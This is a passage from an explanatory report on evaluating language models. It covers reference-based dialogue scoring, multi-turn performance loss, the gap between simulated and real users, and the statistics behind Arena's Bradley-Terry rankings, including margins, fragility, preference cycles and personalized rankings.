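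This can give a helpful answer a low score. In one example, a student who has just failed a mathematics exam asks for help with a problem about how much money Janet has left. The writer's line gives the answer, $3.50, and offers to explain it. The model's line gives the same answer and works through the steps. One annotator called the model's line reasonable but gave it 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest mark for style, though the student may well have preferred the steps.

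Subasic and colleagues argue that their dialogues are focused enough for a single reference line. They had GPT-4o write two continuations for each of 100 UPHELD turns, and it judged 93% of the pairs similar in content, compared with 74% for 100 open-ended questions. This is weak evidence that people would accept only one kind of reply, since most pairs were similar even for the open-ended questions.

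They also tested whether automatic scores could replace the annotators. The table gives the correlation of each method with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Method | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Similarity of meaning (text embeddings) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Single model judge, four versions | 0.23–0.40 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.00–0.13 |
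| Ensemble: linear regression | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble: support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble: random forest | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Text embeddings turn each line into numbers that represent its meaning. The ensembles are statistical models that learn to predict the human rating from all the other scores, including the judges'. Subasic and colleagues claim that the random forest improves on the best single method by 30–40%, but their figures show about 9% for content and 49% for style. On conversations from Arena, the random forest's correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.23 for content and 0.04 for style, so it had mostly learned to predict ratings on UPHELD. The support vector machine did better on Arena, with correlations of 0.49 for content and 0.54 for style.

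The results may understate how good the single judges are, because one of the four prompts asked whether the line seemed natural and human, while the annotators rated whether the information was the same. Judges also did better when the annotators agreed with each other. A yes-or-no judge matched the annotators in 93% of cases when all five gave the same rating, and in about 76% when the most common rating came from only two of them.

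A developer could also raise a model's score by training it on similar dialogues. Subasic and colleagues trained a Llama model on UPHELD conversations that were not in the test, and its content and style scores rose by about 40%, to roughly GPT-5's level. The model had learned to write more like the UPHELD writers, but we can't tell from a fixed history whether users would prefer its replies, because no user is there to respond to them.

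### Splitting one task across several messages

Laban and colleagues let the conversation branch but kept an answer key. They took 600 tasks from existing question sets and split each into pieces of information called shards. One task is to work out how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight and supplies the other facts later.

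GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has access to the whole task, reveals at most one shard per message and chooses the one that best fits the model's last reply. If that reply includes a question about how many snowballs Jay needs, the simulator can give the number. The conversation ends when the model gives the correct answer or the shards run out. According to the 2026 conference version of the paper, the model's best attempt counts, so a model can answer "three hours" before the simulator mentions the melting and still get full marks for "five hours" afterwards.

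The tasks covered programming, database queries, commands to other software, arithmetic, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, with ten runs for every task and condition. On average, models lost 39% of their score when the information arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. The researchers also describe the drop as 25 points, from 90% to 65%, but that figure probably excludes captions and summaries, since no model averaged 90% over all six tasks even with complete instructions.

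Rewording explains little of the loss, since models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the shards at once as a list. They did worse in conversation because they often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then kept relying on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the shards in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it received the complete instruction.

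Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues define a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of a task, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model may therefore succeed at a task in one run and fail completely in another. A recording preserves only one run, which is another reason not to rely on it.

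Newer models still show the drop, though it may be smaller. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes an early 2026 retest by Laban's team in which the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. According to The Decoder, the retest measured the loss against giving the model all the shards at once, whereas the original 39% was measured against the unsplit instruction. Measured the same way as the retest, the original loss was about 36%, so the improvement may be only three points.

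That retest predates the strongest models of autumn 2026. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the effect again in systems that look up documents before answering, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The loss is therefore still common in 2026, but not inevitable.

All these experiments measure how well a model collects requirements that someone has already decided. For example, in the problem about Jay's snowballs, the melting rate stays the same whatever the model suggests. Laban and colleagues do not present their simulator as a realistic user, and Laban expects larger performance losses with people who change their minds.

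### How simulated users differ from people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of simulated and real users were still scarce. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since published a large comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or return an order, and an automatic check compares the final database with the expected result. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, talked with 451 people and 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks.

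The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make the test too easy. One simulator, GPT-4o, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators tended to give names, order numbers and dates all at once, whereas a customer might write only "I need help with a return". They also tended to change course politely when the agent made a mistake, while people complained.

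Some of the 14-point gap may instead come from participants forgetting details of the written instructions they were acting out, which could make the agent fail the database check even if it made no mistake. The check also disagreed with the participants' verdicts. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

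A simulator that makes every model look too good could still rank them correctly. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested this with 909 real conversations in which people used nine models for mathematics tutoring or writing documents. Giving simulators a profile of the user's knowledge and writing style raised the correlation between their ratings and people's from 0.61 to 0.77. This is encouraging, but the correlation covers 27 combinations of model and task difficulty, so some of the agreement may come from people and simulators both giving lower ratings on harder tasks, which wouldn't help an evaluator choose between models.

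None of these results directly covers people who have not decided what they want. Zhou and colleagues gave every participant and simulator a goal. Their figures show that uncertain wording is a poor substitute for indecision. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. Told to return an item, it might write that it thinks it might want to return it, if that's okay. Describing human habits in the prompt for another simulator, GPT-5-mini, made some of its behaviour more lifelike but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

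Unlike a hesitant person, an undecided one doesn't yet know everything they want when the conversation starts. *SimulatorArena* notes that many instructions emerge only during a conversation. The couple planning their Swiss holiday may realize that they don't want to pack every morning with a small child only when they read a plan with four hotels in five days. If the simulator's brief includes this preference, the simulator may state it in the first message. If the brief leaves it out, the simulator has no reason to object to the fourth hotel unless it invents one. An evaluator could tell the simulator to object only after seeing such a plan, but would then have to foresee every plan that might change the couple's minds.

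Simulators also affect how models behave, because developers train assistants on simulated conversations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained assistants with different simulators and had people compare the results. How well an assistant's training carried over to people depended on the simulator used. Poor carryover also showed up in tests with simulators that had not been used in the assistant's training, and the researchers suggest such tests as a practical substitute for testing with people.

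Zhou and colleagues accept that agreement between simulators makes a result more credible, but they still want humans to check any claim about real users. They recommend comparing models broadly with simulators, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. For a request like the Swiss itinerary, the participants would need to be planning their own trips, because people who act out a brief are given preferences to follow.

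## How do votes become a ranking?

Each Arena vote compares only two models. The 427 models in the text ranking form 90,951 possible pairs, so even 9.2 million votes average only about 100 per pair. Voters have probably never compared some pairs, such as LLaMA 13B from 2023 and the newest Gemini. To rank such models in one list, Arena needs a formula that connects them through the opponents they share.

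### From scores to win probabilities

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two models' scores, written θ (theta), into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A beats B is one half. As A's lead grows, the probability rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. The odds of A beating B are e^(θA − θB), so odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B in 55% of votes and B beats C in 55%, each win has odds of 55/45. Even without any votes between A and C, the formula ranks A above C and predicts that A would win at odds of (55/45)², or about 1.49 to 1, which is 59.9% of votes.

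Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Arena fixes the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and sets the rest relative to it.

### Fitting the scores to the votes

Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 55 of 100 votes. If A's true chance of winning is p, the probability of this result is proportional to p^55 × (1 − p)^45, which is largest at p = 0.55. The formula gives A a 0.55 chance of winning when θA − θB = ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

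With hundreds of models, a computer does this for all the votes at once. It adjusts the scores until no change would make those votes more probable. At that point, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

The prediction for a particular pair can still be wrong. Suppose voters prefer A to B 55% of the time and B to C 55% of the time, but A to C only 52% of the time. No three scores can reproduce all three figures. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit predicts that A beats B 52.3% of the time and beats C 54.7% of the time. These predictions give A the correct total number of wins, but each is off by nearly three points.

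The fit can also include influences on votes other than the models' quality. Arena corrects for position and company biases in votes from direct chats by adding a term for each to the score difference. It estimates the size of each effect together with the scores, so a favorable position should not raise a model's score. Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way.

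Arena originally used Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates scores after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. Suppose two models start at 1000 and the largest possible change is 32 points, a common setting in chess. If A wins the first vote and B the second, B finishes about three points ahead, although each has won once. If the votes had arrived in the other order, A would be ahead. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but most language models on Arena stay the same after release. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all votes together, so their order has no effect. Chiang and colleagues say they switched to it because it is better for statistical estimation.

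### What a gap in points means

Arena publishes scores on the scale that chess players know from Elo, on which 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

Here R is the published score. A difference of 1 in θ is 400/ln(10), or about 174 points, on the chess scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the conversion as 400 points per unit of θ, which would make every gap in points represent a smaller advantage. But Arena's published intervals fit the chess scale. Arena gives a margin of error of ±10 points for a model with about 4,300 votes, which is roughly what the chess scale predicts, whereas 400 points per unit would make it roughly ±22.

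Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's ranking in October 2026 with 1525 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026). With an 18-point lead, Gemini would be expected to win 52.6% of comparisons between the two. Even against the model in 30th place, which was 49 points behind at 1476, it would be expected to win only 57.0%.

By mid-November, a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was in first place. The table combines scores and possible ranks from Arena with model names from IT之家's weekly ranking report, *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The last column converts each score gap into a win probability for Carbon.

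| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Possible ranks | Carbon's chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Meta's Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| 24 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 9–50 | 55.9% |
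| 30 | An OpenAI model | 1481 ± 6 | 13,498 | 14–50 | 56.4% |

On 22 November, Arena had Carbon at 1527 and Argon at 1520, a lead worth 51.0%.

These percentages include ties, which the original Bradley-Terry model cannot handle. Huang and colleagues explain that Arena counts each vote for a model as two wins for that model, and each tie as one win for each side. The 52.7% in the table is therefore the percentage of votes Carbon won plus half the percentage that were ties.

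Arena also publishes a version of the ranking that leaves out tied votes. In that version, Carbon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 24 points instead of 19, which corresponds to winning 53.4% of the votes in which people chose a side. About 23% of Carbon's votes were ties. If that share also holds against Opus, about 41 of every 100 votes between the two would go to Carbon, 36 would go to Opus, and 23 would be ties. Leaving out ties stretches the whole scale, so the gap between first and 30th place grows from 45 points to 59 even though voters' preferences are no stronger.

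### Intervals and rank ranges

The number after the ± sign is the score's margin of error. In October, the interval for the leader, Argon, ran from 1516 to 1534 and the runner-up's from 1499 to 1515, so they did not quite overlap. The votes were good evidence that Argon was ahead, but its expected win rate against the runner-up was only 52.6%. In mid-November, the top two intervals overlapped almost completely.

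Arena turns the intervals into a range of possible ranks for each model. According to Arena's explanation of the method, a model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Carbon's interval starts at 1516. Only Argon (up to 1527) and Muse Wonder (up to 1517) have intervals that reach higher, so Carbon could be as low as third. Further down the ranking, the scores are so close together that the range widens quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro is listed 24th but could be anywhere from ninth to 50th.

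Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, which is too generous. Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 would be tied because both could be third, even though their intervals don't touch.

Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good. Carbon and Muse Wonder are 15 points apart, and their intervals overlap by one point. If their errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points, so a direct test would separate them. But a list of 427 models allows so many comparisons that some would pass such a test by chance, which is a reason to prefer a cautious rule.

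### What more votes can settle

Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes. Argon had 4,892 votes and a margin of ±9 in October, and 20,779 votes and a margin of ±5 a month later. Splitting the votes into categories widens the margins because each category has fewer votes. In Arena's ranking of longer conversations, the leading model has 605 votes and a margin of ±25.

Carbon leads Argon by four points, so both intervals would have to shrink to less than ±2 to stop overlapping. The models with margins of ±2 in mid-November had between 125,000 and 154,000 votes each, about 30 times as many as Carbon. Collecting that many votes would show only that people prefer Carbon to Argon 50.6% of the time.

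Huang and colleagues measured the fragility of close rankings in another way, by asking how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change the order. Trying every combination would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and fits the scores again without them. This refit confirms any change the method reports, but the method can miss changes that removing other votes would cause.

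Removing 0.003% of the human votes was enough to change the top model on Arena. In a set of 50,000 votes, the size of one of the sets analysed, that is one or two votes. The votes that most affected the ranking tended to compare replies with similar content. Rankings based on votes by language models were neither more nor less fragile overall than those based on human votes.

The percentage is less alarming than it sounds because most of the votes concern other models. A rough calculation suggests that an analyst would have to remove 50 or 60 of Carbon's wins to erase its four-point lead in November. That is about 0.0006% of all the votes on Arena, but more than 1% of Carbon's own. Removing the same number at random would hardly change the score. The result also doesn't show that the influential votes were mistakes. When two models are nearly level, a few votes must decide which comes first,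 and the intervals already show that the order is uncertain.

But readers who care only about first place will miss the warning, and small changes to the data are routine. Carbon's total fell from 4,273 votes to 4,255 between mid-November and the end of the month, according to IT之家's figures, presumably because Arena had filtered some out. Deliberate interference is a bigger risk. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred added votes changed the top of the ranking.

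MT-Bench, the older test with 80 scripted conversations, was notably more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts. The score gaps between its models may matter as much, since they found that rankings become more fragile as scores get closer. If so, rankings of closely matched models would be fragile even with expert judges.

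### What more votes cannot settle

The basic Bradley-Terry model assumes that each language model has a single quality score, the same for every voter and every prompt. It also assumes that votes are independent once we know the scores, so knowing how someone voted on one pair doesn't help us predict their next vote.

The second assumption mainly affects the margins of error, which are too narrow if one person's votes resemble each other. The 2024 data averaged about 2.7 votes per user. If everyone cast that many, with a correlation of 0.1 between one person's votes, the margins would have to be about 8% wider. Adding votes from new people would offset this widening.

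If the first assumption is false, adding voters won't correct the predictions. In the three-model example, A beats C in 52% of votes, but the best fit predicts 54.7%. With ten million votes, the interval around the fitted scores would almost vanish, but the prediction would still be 54.7%.

Arena's intervals partly allow for this. Chiang and colleagues use "sandwich" standard errors, which estimate variation from the gaps between the actual votes and the predictions rather than from the formula. In large samples, these intervals remain valid even if the formula is wrong. But they are then intervals for the formula's best-fitting scores, which may still predict individual pairs badly.

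In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) propose methods that don't require the votes to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. One option is the average win rate, a model's chance of winning averaged over all its opponents. For A this is (55% + 52%)/2, or 53.5%. The average isn't a prediction for any particular pair, so the unexpected result against C doesn't contradict it. However, it is still an average over opponents and prompts. Frauen and colleagues accept that no ranking method is best in every respect.

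### An average over whatever arrived

When the formula doesn't fit exactly, a score also depends on which models were paired. If Arena had never paired A with C, the fit would put A 70 points ahead of C. With equal numbers of votes on all three pairs, the lead is only about 32 points, although the voters and models are the same. Arena pairs models unevenly because it chooses the pairs for which another vote will reduce uncertainty most. Chiang and colleagues therefore give more weight to votes on rarely chosen pairs, to approximate a tournament where all pairs are equally common. Huang and colleagues describe Arena's calculation without this step.

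No such weighting corrects for the mix of prompts, because there is no agreed list of what people should ask. The mix can decide which model ranks first. In mid-November, Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 19 points on ordinary text prompts, but Opus led by 47 points in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, where it ran at a higher effort setting. At those margins, Opus would win about 47% of text comparisons with Carbon and 57% of web page comparisons. If a site pooled the two, Opus would rank above Carbon if web pages made up more than about 29% of the votes.

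For a fixed question set, the designers choose the mix of topics before testing, and anyone who has the questions can see it. If 100 of 500 questions are about geometry, geometry counts for 20% of every model's score, whenever the model is tested. Adding a model doesn't change the other models' accuracy.

Arena publishes rankings for categories of prompt, so readers can narrow the range of prompts a ranking covers. According to Arena, its software category had 3,086,586 votes on 22 November, about a third of the total. Within that category, the proportion of beginners' questions about spreadsheets to engineers' questions about servers still depends on who visited the site.

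## What happens to the ranking when preferences depend on the person and the prompt?

Suppose model A answers questions in three sentences and model B answers them in two pages. People who want a quick answer choose A 80% of the time, and people who want depth choose A 10% of the time. If 60% of the voters want a quick answer, A wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of the votes, which puts it about 14 points ahead on Arena's scale. If only half want a quick answer, A wins 45% and trails by about 35 points.

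| Voters who want a quick answer | A's share of all votes | A's lead over B in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | +241 |
| 60% | 52% | +14 |
| 57% | 50% | about 0 |
| 50% | 45% | −35 |
| 0% | 10% | −382 |

The models and the voters' tastes are the same in every row, and only the mix of voters changes.

If a company picks A for everyone because A ranks first, 52% of its users get the reply they would have chosen. If it could give A to the people in a hurry and B to the others, 84% would get the reply they prefer. But the company would need to know who is in a hurry, and a prompt such as "Explain inflation" doesn't show that.

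### When no order fits the votes

With three or more models, the pooled votes may not fit any order at all. Take three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, which makes a preference cycle. Each group has a consistent order of preference, and the cycle appears only when the groups' votes are added together. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. It is now usually named after Condorcet, who formalized it later.

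If each pair of models gets the same number of votes, every model wins half of its comparisons and Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score. They would also get equal scores if nobody could tell them apart, so the scores don't show that everyone here has a clear favourite.

Uneven sampling breaks the tie. If A and C are compared half as often as the other pairs, A gets fewer of the comparisons it tends to lose. The best fit then puts A 29 points above B and 58 above C, even though C beats A two to one. Chiang and colleagues give extra weight to rarely chosen pairs, which would restore the tie.

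That weighting doesn't help if a company enters a near-copy of B. A then usually beats two opponents and usually loses to one, and the fit again puts A 29 points above B and 58 above C. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, list this sensitivity to copies as one of the main faults of Bradley-Terry rankings. Near-copies are common on Arena, whose 2025 data include three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

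Cycles are not especially rare in theory. If three people each pick one of the six possible orders of A, B and C at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), if people order replies at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. Arena's 427 models form about 12.9 million groups of three, so the list very probably contains a cycle. A cycle around 200th place would hardly matter to someone choosing among the best models.

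### Looking for cycles in practice

Cycles are hard to count in real votes because each pair of models gets few votes. The 2025 Arena release has 89,193 votes that pick a winner, spread over 52 models. That is about 67 for each pair, which gives a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. If all 52 models were equally good, about a quarter of the groups of three would still look like cycles by chance, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cyclic.

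Most published counts of cycles from 2025 and 2026 do not use human votes on models. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in results from MMLU, a fixed question set that covers 57 subjects. The "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length, and in 51 of the subjects at least one group of three measurements produced a cycle among the models. Accuracy alone cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each model a single number and numbers always have an order. A fixed question set can therefore have the same problem when its owners care about several qualities at once.

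Chawla and colleagues looked for hidden groups behind inconsistent choices. They started from a rule that any single list of scores must obey, whatever the formula, if the remaining variation is independent noise of the same kind. The rule is that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by at least the larger of the two margins. If A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and A beats C only 52% of the time, the results break this rule without forming a cycle.

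In one study, researchers asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between jokes, moral dilemmas and other items, and found that a single list of scores could not explain the answers. They also fitted a mixture of several lists to human answers about which person a runaway car should sacrifice, and people's choices corresponded to about 2.6 separate orders of preference. This makes it plausible that people's combined preferences form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but moral dilemmas probably divide people more than replies to a request for a recipe.

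There is some evidence against a cycle at the top of the Arena ranking. Khalaf and colleagues analysed pooled Arena votes with a voting method that returns a single winner only if that model loses to no other in a direct comparison. The method returned only Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cycles may exist lower down, but a newcomer asking for the best model on average would have got a clear answer from those data.

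### How much rankings change with language and topic

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue from the 2025 release that Arena's pooled ranking represents its voters badly. They report that 72% of the votes other than ties cancel out, meaning that another voter chose the opposite way on the same pair of models. (Their abstract puts it at nearly two-thirds.)

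Most votes can cancel out even when voters have identical tastes, so heavy cancellation does not show that their tastes conflict. If a model wins 64% of the votes on a pair, the 36% against it cancel an equal number of votes for it, so 72% of all votes cancel. Voters with identical tastes would produce the same figure if each had a 64% chance of choosing the better model. If the vote were as close as 55% to 45%, 90% of the votes would cancel.

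Moondra and colleagues also calculate that the top model on Arena has only a 53% chance of beating the 50th-place model, which is 50 points below it. On the chess rating scale that Arena uses, a 50-point gap corresponds to a 57% chance. Neither figure is enough to support the paper's claim that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, because that also depends on the number of votes.

Their comparison of languages is better evidence. They fitted a separate ranking to the votes in each language family, and the five leading models in the pooled ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Grouping the votes by hour or by Arena's broad task tags separated the models much less than grouping by language.

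Small samples exaggerate the effect. The researchers kept every group with at least 50 votes, but with 50 votes, each of the 52 models has only about two comparisons. If a model wins both, the fit can raise its score without limit. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, which overstates accuracy most for the smallest groups. Random groups of votes showed a smaller spread of scores, which supports the researchers' conclusion if those groups were as small as the language groups.

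Rankings may also differ between languages for reasons that have little to do with taste. A model can write good English and clumsy Thai, and Thai readers might all agree about that. People who need a model for Thai are then better off with a ranking for Thai, which is easy to choose because they know what language they write in.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided the same release by topic. They had language models describe and group the prompts, then corrected the groups by hand, producing 8 broad, 53 medium and 400 narrow categories. They compared the ranking in each medium category with the overall ranking using Spearman's correlation, which compares orders rather than scores and is −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

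| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web page design and code | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses. Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on prompts about political and historical disputes than it did overall, though it had few votes there.

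A medium category averages about 2,600 votes, or roughly 97 comparisons per model, so chance must explain some of these movements. It probably doesn't explain most of them, because the rankings in some everyday topics were almost identical to the overall ranking. MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics is also far too lopsided to be due to chance.

The pooled ranking counts every vote equally, so some of these topics get far more weight than others. About 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI, because developers use the site heavily. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner 79% of the time, although the replies often barely differed. Versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" appeared 205 times.

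### How much rankings change from person to person

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared it with the pooled ranking. The correlation averaged 0.043 and ranged from −0.547 to 0.747 across users. Taken at face value, these correlations would make the pooled ranking almost useless for predicting which models a particular user prefers.

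The average correlation of 0.043 probably overstates how much tastes differ, because each personal ranking rests on few votes. Someone who casts 50 votes on 20 models judges each model about five times, on different prompts, and another 50 votes could produce a very different order. An evaluator could check this by splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings. If the correlation between those rankings were also near zero, the 0.043 would mostly reflect chance.

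The paper also reports that about 70% of users had a correlation below 0.50. That figure can't describe the same set of values, because with an average of 0.043 and the reported standard deviation of 0.283, fewer than 30% of users can be at or above 0.50. The 70% may come from the Elo version of the rankings, which the researchers also calculated.

Comparing groups avoids part of the problem, because each group has many more votes than one person. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) measured how far a model's rank within each group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliations and 1.3 for ethnic groups. People aged 55 and over called ties in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for those under 35.

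Splitting the votes into groups inevitably shifts the ranking somewhat, so the shift of 1.3 places may be mostly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger effect of age, unless the age groups were much smaller. But even that shift, about three places, is modest next to MiniMax-M1's 18 in mathematics. On this evidence, what people ask probably changes the ranking more than their age or politics, although none of these studies fully separates the two, since older and younger people may ask different things.

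### Rankings for narrower kinds of prompt

The obvious remedy is to fit a separate ranking for each category, as Arena does for software and for longer conversations. If the categories separated quick questions from deep ones, A would lead by 241 points in one ranking and trail by 382 in the other.

A category with a tenth of the votes has margins of error about three times as wide as the full ranking. Jung and colleagues used 400 narrow categories, which left only about 13 comparisons per model in each. They applied a statistical correction that pulls win rates based on few votes towards the average. This prevents absurd results but also hides some models that really are unusually good in one category.

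*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to read a prompt and produce a Bradley-Terry score for every ranked model on that prompt, instead of using fixed categories. The language model learns to predict people's votes, so it can use votes on similar questions to score models on a new question about tax law. An operator can then send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score.

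The result is a prediction, and for most prompts no one has voted on the same question, so evaluators have to test the system as a whole on votes they kept out of the training. The system also uses only the words of the prompt, so two people who type "Explain inflation" get the same scores, whether they want three sentences or two pages. In the 60/40 mix, it would send both of them to A, just as the pooled ranking would.

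Jung and colleagues instead let readers set the weights. In their interface, a reader selects categories, gives some more weight than others and sees how the ranking changes. In their hypothetical example, a team building a tutoring app for teenagers drops the software categories, keeps the school subjects and gives extra weight to explanations that suit the audience. In the two-group example, a reader who expects 80% of their users to want a quick answer would find that A wins 66% of the weighted votes. If they expected only 20% to want one, A would win 24% and they would choose B.

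This only works for differences that someone has recorded. The categories describe topics, and readers usually can't tell from a topic how long an answer the user wanted. Readers may also misjudge their own users, or adjust the weights until their favourite model comes first. Jung and colleagues tried the interface with ten people with experience building or evaluating AI models. The interviews suggest that participants understood the rankings better, but the interviews can't show that anyone chose a better model.

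### Averaging without the Bradley-Terry formula

Frauen and colleagues build a single ranking without the formula. For each prompt, they first estimate the chance that each model would beat each of the others. They then average a score calculated from these chances over all the prompts. Finally, they compare the estimates with the actual votes and correct the average for the errors, giving extra weight to pairs of models that were rarely compared.

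The correction makes the margins of error much more reliable. In simulated data with known true scores, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 5% to 20% of the time without the correction, and 85% to 97% of the time with it.

An analyst still has to choose what to average, and the choice can change the ranking. In the 60/40 mix, A has the higher average win rate, 52%. But if the analyst calculates the gap in Bradley-Terry points for each group and then averages the gaps, the result is 0.6 × 241 − 0.4 × 382, or about −8, which puts B ahead. This happens because the people who want depth have the more lopsided preference, and a scale based on odds gives lopsided preferences more weight. Both averages are correct, but neither shows whether a particular user should choose A or B.

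On about 33,000 early Arena prompts with 20 models, Frauen and colleagues' rankings were largely consistent with an existing ranking from a simpler method, so the simpler method worked nearly as well on those data. Their own method becomes unstable when some models are rarely compared on some kinds of prompt, because a few votes get very large weights. It also assumes that, once the prompt is accounted for, missing comparisons don't differ systematically from the ones people made.

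### Choosing several models instead of one

Moondra and colleagues suggest publishing a portfolio, a handful of rankings that together suit most voters. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winning model a high enough probability of winning, such as 65%. Their simplest procedure starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, adds the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and repeats this until few votes are left. At the 65% level, five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the pooled ranking.

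The comparison favors the portfolio more than it appears to, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. Any strict ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote if the score gaps were large, but that pair would help no one. Several of the chosen rankings come from small groups, such as Dutch prompts tagged as creative and Arabic prompts about code. A user who writes in English cannot know before voting which of the five to follow.

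A portfolio of models is easier to use, since someone can try all of them. Moondra and colleagues report that six well-chosen models cover about twice as many votes as the top six of the pooled ranking. However, they had to estimate how voters would have judged models the voters never saw, and the estimate depends on the rankings used to make it. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 10.6% of the votes in the calculation for the pooled ranking and 16.2% in one of the calculations for a portfolio, so some of the portfolio's advantage comes from the estimation method. The idea of a portfolio is still sound, because the top places of a pooled ranking often go to similar models, and a third version of Gemini adds little for someone who dislikes the first two.

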